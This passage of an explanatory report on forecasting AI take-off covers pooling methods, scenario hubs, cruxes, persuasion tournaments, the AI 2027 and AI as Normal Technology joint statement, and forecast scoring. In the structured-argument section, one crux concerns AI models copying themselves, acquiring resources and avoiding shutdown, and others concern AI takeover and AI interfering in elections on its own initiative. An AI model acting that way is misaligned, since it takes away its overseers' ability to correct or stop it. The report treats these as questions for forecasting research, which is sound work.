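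Other results from the project also favour careful pooling over simple averages. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that prices in a prediction market, where people bet on events, were more accurate than the simple mean of the other forecasters' predictions. But teams' forecasts beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts and people with good records, and corrected the pooled probabilities. *Elite-Only Financial Markets* reports that Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock later found that complex pooling also beat simpler methods, with 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions.

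These findings don't transfer directly to take-off. The tournament's questions stayed open for about 102 days on average and concerned events such as whether France would withdraw 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. Dozens of questions resolved each year, so the researchers could tune their exponents and weights. AI forecasters can do this for benchmarks, but not for take-off, because it hasn't happened.

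### Two camps and an empty middle

Pooling is harder when people forecast a date rather than a yes-or-no event, because each person gives a whole distribution. Suppose half of a panel expects an SAR around 2028, with a standard deviation of one year, and the other half expects it around 2050, with a standard deviation of five years.

One option is to average probabilities, so for each date the publisher averages the forecasters' chances that the SAR will have arrived by then. Another is to average quantiles, so the pooled 10% date is the average of everyone's 10% dates, the pooled median is the average of everyone's medians, and so on. These sound like minor variations, but they give wildly different results:

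| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two peaks, at 2028 and 2050 | One peak, at 2039 |
| Mean date | 2039 | 2039 |
| Standard deviation | 11.6 years | 3 years |
| Chance of arrival by the start of 2030 | 49% | 0.1% |
| Chance of arrival between 2036 and 2042 | 3% | 68% |

Averaging quantiles has turned a strong disagreement into a confident forecast that neither camp made. The early camp thinks there is almost no chance of an SAR first arriving between 2036 and 2042, and the late camp puts the chance at only about 5%. A government that planned for 2039 would be unprepared for the earlier arrival that half its advisers expect.

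The two methods always have the same mean, and averaging quantiles always gives the narrower distribution, as Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) show in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*. The variance of averaged probabilities has two parts:

variance of the pool = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Here the first part is 13 and the second part, which comes from the disagreement between the camps, is 121. Averaging quantiles discards the second part, which is nearly all of the uncertainty.

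That can be reasonable when forecasters are all trying to estimate the same distribution and differ because of random errors. Lichtendahl and colleagues used economists' forecasts of growth and inflation to argue that averaging quantiles can produce better forecasts. Averaging probabilities, by contrast, produces a distribution that is too wide when the individual distributions are well calibrated but different.

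In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) compared averaging quantiles with averaging probabilities by simulating an epidemic in a population of 1,000 with four models. When two models assumed that immunity wears off and two assumed that it lasts, averaging quantiles put a peak in probability between 1,000 and 1,500 total infections, in a gap between the likely outcomes. Averaging probabilities did better in 84% of simulated futures. But immunity hardly affected the largest number of infections in one week, and the models' forecasts of that number differed mostly because they assumed different speeds of spread. When the true speed was the average of the assumed speeds, averaging quantiles did better 71% of the time.

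Real panels provide another reason for caution. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) reviewed 49 studies of expert judgment. Averaging quantiles gave the most precise forecasts on average, but in 28 of the studies a standard statistical test would reject the claim that those forecasts were accurate.

Forecasters who disagree about whether AI can improve itself through software alone are like the models that differed on immunity. Their disagreement isn't noise, so a publisher should average their probabilities. Reporting only the pooled median is still a bad idea. In the example above, it falls in late 2031, which neither camp considers likely, and it would jump to 2045 if one member of a ten-person panel moved from the early camp to the late one.

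### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Some forecasters disagree because they expect different things to happen outside their models. One may expect a treaty on AI chips while another doesn't. One solution is to have everyone forecast the same named scenarios and pool the results within each one. Epidemiologists did this in the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) assess its record in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*.

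The Hub began in December 2020 and completed sixteen rounds of projections by November 2022. A typical round went like this:

1. The coordinators asked health officials what they needed to know, then chose two uncertainties, such as how many people would accept a vaccine and how easily a new variant would spread.
2. They set a high and a low level for each, which made four scenarios, and refined the definitions with the modellers.
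3. Between four and nine teams independently projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths under every scenario, from 12 to 52 weeks ahead. They gave 23 quantiles for each figure rather than a single guess.
4. The coordinators averaged the teams' probabilities within each scenario. From the fourth round onwards, they first dropped the highest and lowest probability at each value, so that one odd model couldn't distort the result.
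5. They discussed the main findings with the teams and published a report, on average five weeks after settling the scenarios.

Scenario projections are hard to score because they can fail when the model is bad or when the scenario never happens. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues therefore judged the models only on the scenarios closest to what happened, and only until an unexpected variant took over, which left 31% of the material.

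The pool did well against single models. There were 42 comparisons, three for each of the fourteen rounds that the Hub published. The pool came first in 19 of them, more often than any individual model, and in the top three in 39. It also corrected much of the teams' overconfidence. The true figure should fall inside a 95% range 95% of the time:

| | Pool | Median single model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
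| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

A typical team's ranges missed more than half the time, and the pool's ranges still missed about four times as often as they should have. The pool's errors were 39% to 58% smaller than those of a naive model that assumed current levels would continue, but larger than those of ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead, which usually used newer data.

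The pool identified only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when hospitals most need a warning. It also missed the timing and size of the Delta wave in 2021, even though the scenarios covered the right range for how easily Delta spread. Getting the scenario right doesn't help much if all the models leave out the same things, in this case the faster-than-expected loss of immunity and changes in people's behaviour.

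Unexpected variants invalidated the scenarios in seven of the fourteen published rounds, after an average of 22 weeks and a median of 16, including the delay before publication. The Hub cancelled its tenth round because the Omicron variant emerged before the release. From the thirteenth round onwards, the coordinators included hypothetical new variants that could evade immunity, and no later surprise invalidated a round. That change was sensible, but there were no data to check the assumptions against, so the later scenarios may have held up partly because they were harder to prove wrong.

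The projections were still useful to officials, who drew on two rounds of them when deciding in September 2022 to recommend updated boosters for a wide range of ages. For that decision, the difference between the scenarios with and without boosters mattered more than the exact number of cases in either. In June 2023, the Hub projected six scenarios two years ahead, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*.

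AI forecasters could copy this with fairly little effort. A coordinator could define four scenarios by crossing fast or slow growth in computing power with a binding treaty or none. The AI Futures Project, Epoch AI and a sceptic such as Naam could then each estimate the chance of an SAR by several dates in every scenario. If they still disagreed about a world with fast growth and no treaty, readers would know that the disagreement didn't come from different expectations about a treaty. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes software that infectious disease modellers already share for running such hubs.

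To combine the scenarios, the coordinator should weight each one by its probability rather than treat them as equally likely. Suppose the pooled chance of an SAR by the end of 2028 is 50% without a treaty and 10% with one. If a treaty has a 10% chance, the overall figure is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10% = 46%. If it has an 80% chance, the overall figure is 18%. Someone who doesn't want to put a probability on the treaty should publish the two conditional forecasts without combining them.

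### When to publish the pool, the spread or both

A small panel forecasting take-off should normally publish both the combined number and the individual forecasts. "Mean 37%, from forecasts of 2%, 30% and 80%" fits on one line, and readers who dislike the mean can calculate something else. The panel should choose its rule for combining forecasts before it collects them. Otherwise, a member who wants a low number could argue for extremizing after seeing that it would lower the result.

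The pooled forecast alone is enough when the individual forecasts are close together, say 28%, 30% and 35%, and rest on broadly similar assumptions. It can also be enough for a reader who has to act before more evidence can arrive, as with the bin Laden raid.

Publishers should not combine forecasts when the forecasters have answered different questions, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did before they agreed on how to treat government slowdowns. No method of combining such forecasts gives a meaningful number. Publishers should either get everyone to forecast the same thing first or print the forecasts separately, each with its assumptions.

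For dates, pooled probabilities of arrival by the end of 2027, 2030, 2035 and 2050 are much better than an average date, and a chart with every forecaster's curve is better still. A report on a large panel can't show hundreds of curves legibly, but it can give the number of forecasters, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of their answers, and whether those answers form separate clusters.

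## Finding out why forecasters disagree

A chart with two clusters of forecasts shows that a panel is split, but it doesn't show what could bring the two sides together. One way to find out is to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a forecaster's view on the main question. A crux is most useful when people will learn its answer years before they can answer the main question.

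### What a crux is worth

A question's value to a forecaster depends on how far each answer would move the forecast, weighted by the chance of that answer. People tend to call a question a crux if one of its answers would shock them, but a forecaster who gives that answer a 0.1% chance will almost certainly learn nothing from the question.

Suppose Ann gives a 60% chance that take-off will last less than a year, and Ben gives 10%. They both consider whether an AI company will double its rate of software improvement by the end of 2028 without using more chips.

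| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fast take-off, as of today | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of a fast take-off after a yes | 75% | 46% |
| Chance of a fast take-off after a no | 45% | 6% |
| Average movement | 15 points | 7.2 points |

Ben's average movement is 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.2 points. To be consistent, his two conditional forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to his current forecast of 10% (0.1 × 46% + 0.9 × 6% = 10%).

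Ann and Ben are 50 points apart now. They would be 29 points apart after a yes and 39 after a no, so either answer would bring them closer together. Based on their own probabilities for the answer, Ann expects a gap of 34 points and Ben expects 38. The answer to a different question might change Ann's forecast a lot and Ben's not at all, which could drive them further apart.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), measure movement on a logarithmic scale, because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If a forecast goes from *p* to *q*, the movement is:

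*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

They average this over the possible answers, then divide by what the forecaster would gain from learning the answer to the main question. By this measure, the chip question is worth 7% of the maximum to Ann and 16% to Ben, even though Ben's forecast changes by fewer points.

Even good questions score low on this scale. Suppose someone gives AI a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the answer to a question has a 20% chance of lowering that estimate to about 6% and an 80% chance of raising it to about 30%. Most people would call that question important, but it scores only about 5% of the maximum.

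### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They forecast alone at first, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's work. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

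The median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The groups also disagreed about the total risk from all causes, though proportionally less for catastrophe. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median expert's estimates as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the median superforecaster's as 9% and 1%.

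Months of discussion, with rewards for persuading people, hardly narrowed the groups' disagreement about AI. The groups were often much closer on short-term questions, so most of their dispute was about what would happen later.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

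| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four, because better language models drove them all. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the experts a combined probability about 65 times the superforecasters', but that would be overwhelming evidence for the experts' view of AI only if the outcomes were independent.

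The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off. Perhaps experts expect more change in their own fields, and in this period that made their forecasts more accurate only in AI.

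Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The average individual did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. Most importantly for the dispute over AI, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so checking who was right about 2025 would have helped very little in deciding whom to trust about 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

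### Eight weeks of structured argument

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the participants hadn't argued for long enough or hadn't heard the best arguments. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely come across the case for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

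It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on a forum, held one-to-one video calls with members of the other group, and helped produce about 250 possible cruxes. Everyone then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of another four.

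The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

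Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. The search for cruxes, questions whose answers would narrow the disagreement, turned up little. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. A yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, while a no would slightly lower the concerned group's forecast. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

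The two groups mostly wanted to know different things:

- The sceptics cared about whether AI would interfere in an election on its own initiative, and whether anyone was likely to develop a technology that could kill everyone.
- The concerned group cared about war between major powers and progress on alignment. If most people who had studied the problem carefully agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned forecast would drop to 2%. The median sceptic's wouldn't change at all.
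- Neither group's median member would learn anything from whether the American economy grew by more than 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the government made companies test AI before releasing it.

For each group, the most valuable question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. That is reasonable if they trust those people to notice important evidence. But if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, a group could keep a mistaken view for a long time.

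The 5% figure makes the dispute look harder to resolve than it is. Arithmetic partly explains why the figure is so low. Somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The researchers also asked about one crux at a time, and several surprising answers together might move people much further. They also chose participants for how strongly they disagreed, so a less polarised group might converge more.

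The disagreement also narrowed when the researchers asked about longer periods. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90% and the concerned group's was 88%. For a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the sceptics' median year for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

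The typical sceptic expected very capable AI this century but thought it would take more than three hundred years after that to take over. The sceptics and the concerned group roughly agreed that the technology would arrive, but disagreed enormously about how fast its effects would follow. This disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group began from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

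Academics who try adversarial collaboration report somewhat better results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 completed projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The sample excluded scholars whose projects collapsed, which probably makes the method look better than it is. The academics could also usually test the disputed point with an experiment, which nobody can do for a take-off.

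### A joint statement from two camps

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI would change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In November they joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team to publish *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft.

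By "strong AGI" they mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They list eleven points of agreement, and most of the important ones contain a disagreement:

| Both sides agree | They still disagree about |
|---|---|
| Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology, and automating part of AI research speeds it up only moderately | Whether today's systems are leading to strong AGI, or whether building it will take a long process of trial and error in the real world |
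| Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all | Whether this will happen. The *AI 2027* authors think it is more likely than not |
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much a benchmark reveals about whether AI can do the job |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | Whether such failures will last another five or ten years or much longer |
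| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so safety can't depend on it alone | Whether other methods of control would work on strong AGI |
| Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves itself would cause an intelligence explosion or run into other limits, such as a lack of real-world data |

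The remaining four points are about policy. Both sides want to keep today's AI from controlling critical systems, make developers more transparent, build expertise in government, and let useful AI spread through the economy.

This list is useful to a minister who has to act without knowing who is right. It is much less useful for settling the disagreement, because predictions that both sides share can't distinguish between them. For example, if AI beats every benchmark but still books people on the wrong flight, both camps will have expected it. Several of the list's authors noticed this problem at a workshop in July 2025, where they spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none.

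Some of the agreement was also fragile. All five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely", with medians of 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. By August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI, a similar milestone, was November 2028. That forecast isn't quite comparable because it assumed the fastest feasible progress, but he could no longer comfortably sign that part of the statement. The two camps may therefore now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in 2025, and the end of 2028 would be a fair date to check it.

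According to a commenter in the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The near date is a strength of this crux, but "fairly general-purpose" and "worked" are vague enough that people could disagree about whether it has happened. A crux needs definitions as precise as those in any other forecasting question.

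### Four pictures of automated research

The workshop in question took place behind closed doors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants kept talking past each other because they had different pictures of how AI would automate AI research. They describe four:

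- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times more productive. Faster progress removes each bottleneck soon after it appears.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share of the research, but each improvement gives too little help with the next one, and progress levels off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some tasks, such as coding, but the tasks it can't do set the pace.
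- **Expanding pie.** Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs something new that AI can't yet do. Research may go very fast, but people stay central to it.

Amdahl's law is a rule from computer science. If AI does a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does 90% of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole becomes about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could only make it ten times faster, because people would still have to do the other 10%. Someone who expects an explosion can accept this formula and believe that *f* will reach 100%, while someone with the fourth picture thinks *f* will keep falling back as new kinds of work appear.

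Toner and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to decide between fast and slow views using evidence gathered in advance, because each side can explain away evidence against its view. If AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, this suggests limited general intelligence to a sceptic, but someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up once they improve. If AI is automating more research tasks every month, those who expect fast progress may see the start of an explosion. Sceptics can reply that companies are automating the easiest tasks to specify and check, and will soon reach tasks that are harder to specify and check.

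The most informative evidence would show whether AI can choose research directions and run whole programmes of experiments, but Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for these skills. They also warn that such evidence may not appear until shortly before AI can do everything.

The participants nevertheless agreed that evidence was worth collecting and that an intelligence explosion was plausible enough to prepare for. They wanted better measures of how AI handles messy tasks and learns on the job. They also wanted companies to reveal how they divide their research spending, how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, and how fast their training methods are improving. Another proposed indicator was whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. This comes close to a crux, at least for the fourth picture, which is wrong if researchers run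 out of such work. If they keep having to take on more of it, people will probably remain necessary for some time.

### Three cruxes and how they multiply

Sarma and colleagues reduce the wider debate about AGI to three cruxes. The first is capability, or whether scaling up existing kinds of AI will be enough. The second is diffusion, or how quickly businesses and governments will put AI to use. The third is take-off, or whether AI that speeds up AI research will make the later milestones arrive much sooner.

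These three cruxes help sort forecasters. Cotra's fast and slow views mostly differ on the third. Kapoor and Narayanan differ from *AI 2027* on all three, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees with them about diffusion and about whether AI progress has strict "speed limits". An economist could agree with Kokotajlo about capability and take-off but still expect companies to take decades to reorganise around the results.

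Having three cruxes also helps to explain why answering one of them may settle little. Suppose AI will transform the world within ten years only if the answers to all three questions are yes. One forecaster gives each yes an 80% chance, assuming the earlier answers were also yes, and another gives each 50%. Their overall forecasts are 0.8³ = 51% and 0.5³ = 12.5%, a gap of about 39 points. If the first answer turns out to be yes, their forecasts rise to 64% and 25%, but the gap is still 39 points. A second yes would narrow it only to 30 points. A no to any of the questions would reduce both forecasts to zero and end the disagreement.

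The best test may therefore be one that could show that a necessary step is impossible, or at least very slow. A string of AI successes would do less to bring these two closer to agreement.

### Whether to expect convergence

According to a famous argument, honest, rational people shouldn't be able to disagree like this. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If perfectly rational people start with the same prior probabilities, and they all know each other's current probabilities and that everyone is rational, their current probabilities must be identical. They don't need to share their evidence, because another rational person's forecast is itself a reason to change one's own.

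Forecasters who respond to evidence in the same way can still disagree because they started with different priors. Suppose one gives a fast take-off a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, and both then see evidence that is four times as likely if a fast take-off is coming than if one isn't. Bayes' rule takes them to 80% and about 4%, so the gap between them grows from 49 percentage points to 76. After five independent pieces of evidence that strong, they would be at 99.9% and 91%. Different priors can therefore keep forecasters disagreeing for a long time, but enough evidence will overcome them.

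More evidence won't bring forecasters closer together if they disagree about what it means. The example assumes that both forecasters think the evidence is four times as likely before a fast take-off. METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 moved Lifland and his colleagues towards earlier dates, but someone who thinks results on well-specified tasks reveal little about the rest of research could reasonably treat the same finding as almost no evidence. Ten more reports like it would move that person very little. The CSET workshop ran into this problem, which is more serious than a difference in priors.

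One reason to expect forecasters to converge is that they already agree on a surprising amount. The two camps in Asterisk had similar expectations for the next few years, and the sceptics and concerned participants both expected very powerful AI this century. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments, but many said they would respond to a demonstration of dangerous capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan have also acknowledged that if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong. The fast view, in turn, becomes easier to refute as the forecast dates for AC and TED-AI approach. For example, if strong AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, anyone who expected it by 2028 will have to explain why.

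However, two serious attempts at persuasion barely moved anyone on the central question, even though the people in the second had worked hard to understand each other. The sceptics also want demonstrations before they change their minds, so agreement is likely to come late. If take-off lasts less than a year, the demonstration that convinces them could come when there is little time left to act on it. The fast camp, meanwhile, can postpone its dates by a few years whenever nothing dramatic happens, without giving up the underlying model.

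Forecasters will probably agree on what AI can do in a given year well before they agree on take-off. Governments shouldn't wait for a consensus on take-off before acting on it.

Forecasters can still make their disagreements easier to settle by saying in advance how they would interpret new evidence. Before METR studies another company, for example, Kokotajlo and Naam could each write down the probability they give to the company's rate of improvement having doubled, and their take-off forecasts if it has and if it hasn't. If Naam's two forecasts were the same, readers would know that this study couldn't change his mind, and somebody could ask him to propose a study that would.

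## Scoring and revising forecasts when the technology moves fast

Writing a forecast down in advance only helps if somebody checks it afterwards. For yes-or-no events, most forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

### The Brier score

The score is the squared distance between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

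Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Suppose Kim gives a 70% chance that an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive by the end of 2028, and Lee gives 30%. If it arrives, Kim scores 0.09 and Lee scores 0.49. If it doesn't, the scores swap. Somebody who says 50% gets 0.25 either way. (Some tournaments add the errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score.)

Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating or hedging. If Kim believes 70%, her expected score for saying so is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% would worsen it to 0.30, and saying 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

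The same method works for dates if forecasters give probabilities for several deadlines. Say Kim gives AC a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 80% by the end of 2032, and it arrives in 2028. Her scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.11.

A single score is weak evidence of skill, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If something happens that one forecaster had put at 4% and another at 0.4%, they score 0.92 and 0.99, although the second had thought it ten times less likely. The logarithmic score, −ln(*p*) for an event that happens, separates them better, at 3.2 and 5.5. But it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0%, so one careless answer can ruin a good record.

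### Stories and untested conditions

Neither rule can score claims that have no probabilities attached, and a scenario like *AI 2027* contains hundreds of claims but gives probabilities for few of them. Counting hits and misses is a poor substitute, because a writer can collect hits by including things that almost everyone expects, and critics and admirers will choose different claims to count. Authors could solve much of this by picking twenty claims before publication and giving each a probability.

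A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If no president attempts Plan A from *AI 2040*, for example, nobody will be able to score Lifland's estimate of a 72% chance that the plan would avoid an AI takeover.

Tournament organisers usually cancel a question when the condition it assumes doesn't hold. That is fair to the forecasters, but it can leave a misleading record. Governments are most likely to impose a slowdown when AI seems to be speeding up, so forecasts that assume no slowdown will tend to be scored in calmer futures and go unchecked where they matter most.

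### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

The scenario's forecasters have also compared the pace of real events with the pace they predicted. In February 2026 they put progress at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that they had moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032.

An event that *AI 2027* places in October 2027 is 30 months after publication. If the pace stays constant, the event would take 46 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and happen in February 2029. At 90%, it would happen in January 2028. But AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, so we can't infer much about the later dates from a small early delay.

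The 65% also averages very different quantities, which Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed in comments on a review at Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI. Company revenues and valuations together were at 80% of the predicted pace, although valuations alone were at 44%. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research, the most important quantity in the story, was at only 17%.

Kokotajlo explained that the last figure looks so bad mostly because the team changed its estimate of the starting point. They had decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought when they wrote the scenario. Suppose forecasters expect AI's speed-up of research to grow from 20% to 50% in a year, and it ends the year at 25%. Counted from 20%, it has grown by 5 points, a sixth of the predicted 30. If they now think it started at zero, it has grown by 25 points, five-sixths of the prediction, and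 their forecast was wrong about the level more than about the growth.

The grades then rose. Valuations caught up with the scenario within a few months, and revenue passed it. By August Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 75%. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the authors estimated that the speed-up from AI, the measure furthest behind in February, was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Some of that change is real progress, but the February and November grades both rest on estimates of something nobody can observe directly, and readers shouldn't rely heavily on a single grade that swings this far.

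### Todd's comparison of forecasters

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd himself. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the executives promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

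| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
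| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The largest miss was in mathematics. The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't formally validated the result. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027.

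Todd says he underestimated AI progress because of two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he predicted a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. They usually follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so models can soon do well on a benchmark even if their current scores are low.

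His comparison is useful, but it can't show who understands take-off. Most of the measures rose for the same reason, so they amount to far fewer than six independent tests. Epoch AI found that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 also tend to make bolder benchmark forecasts, so a year of fast progress makes all of them look good, whatever their reasons. Forecasters who expected little change in employment or economic growth, including Todd, were also right. In the earlier persuasion tournament, short-term accuracy barely correlated with views on long-term risk.

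### Revising a whole scenario set

Once a group has put probabilities on its scenarios, it can use Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities when new evidence arrives, rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a government office assigns a 40% chance to slow progress, 40% to moderate progress and 20% to rapid progress. Outside investigators then report that a leading AI company is improving its models twice as fast as before. The office might think such a report has a 5% chance of appearing if progress is slow, 20% if it is moderate and 60% if it is rapid. A more skeptical official might put those chances at 15%, 25% and 40%.

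| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the report | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Strong reading: chance of such a report | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability multiplied by that chance | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| **Probability afterwards** | **9%** | **36%** | **55%** |
| Weak reading: chance of such a report | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Probability multiplied by that chance | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
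| **Probability afterwards** | **25%** | **42%** | **33%** |

Both readings make rapid progress more likely, but only the strong one makes it the most likely scenario. The doubtful official can still believe the investigators are honest, because the same report could appear even if progress were slow. The company might have been catching up with its rivals, or its tests might exaggerate the improvement.

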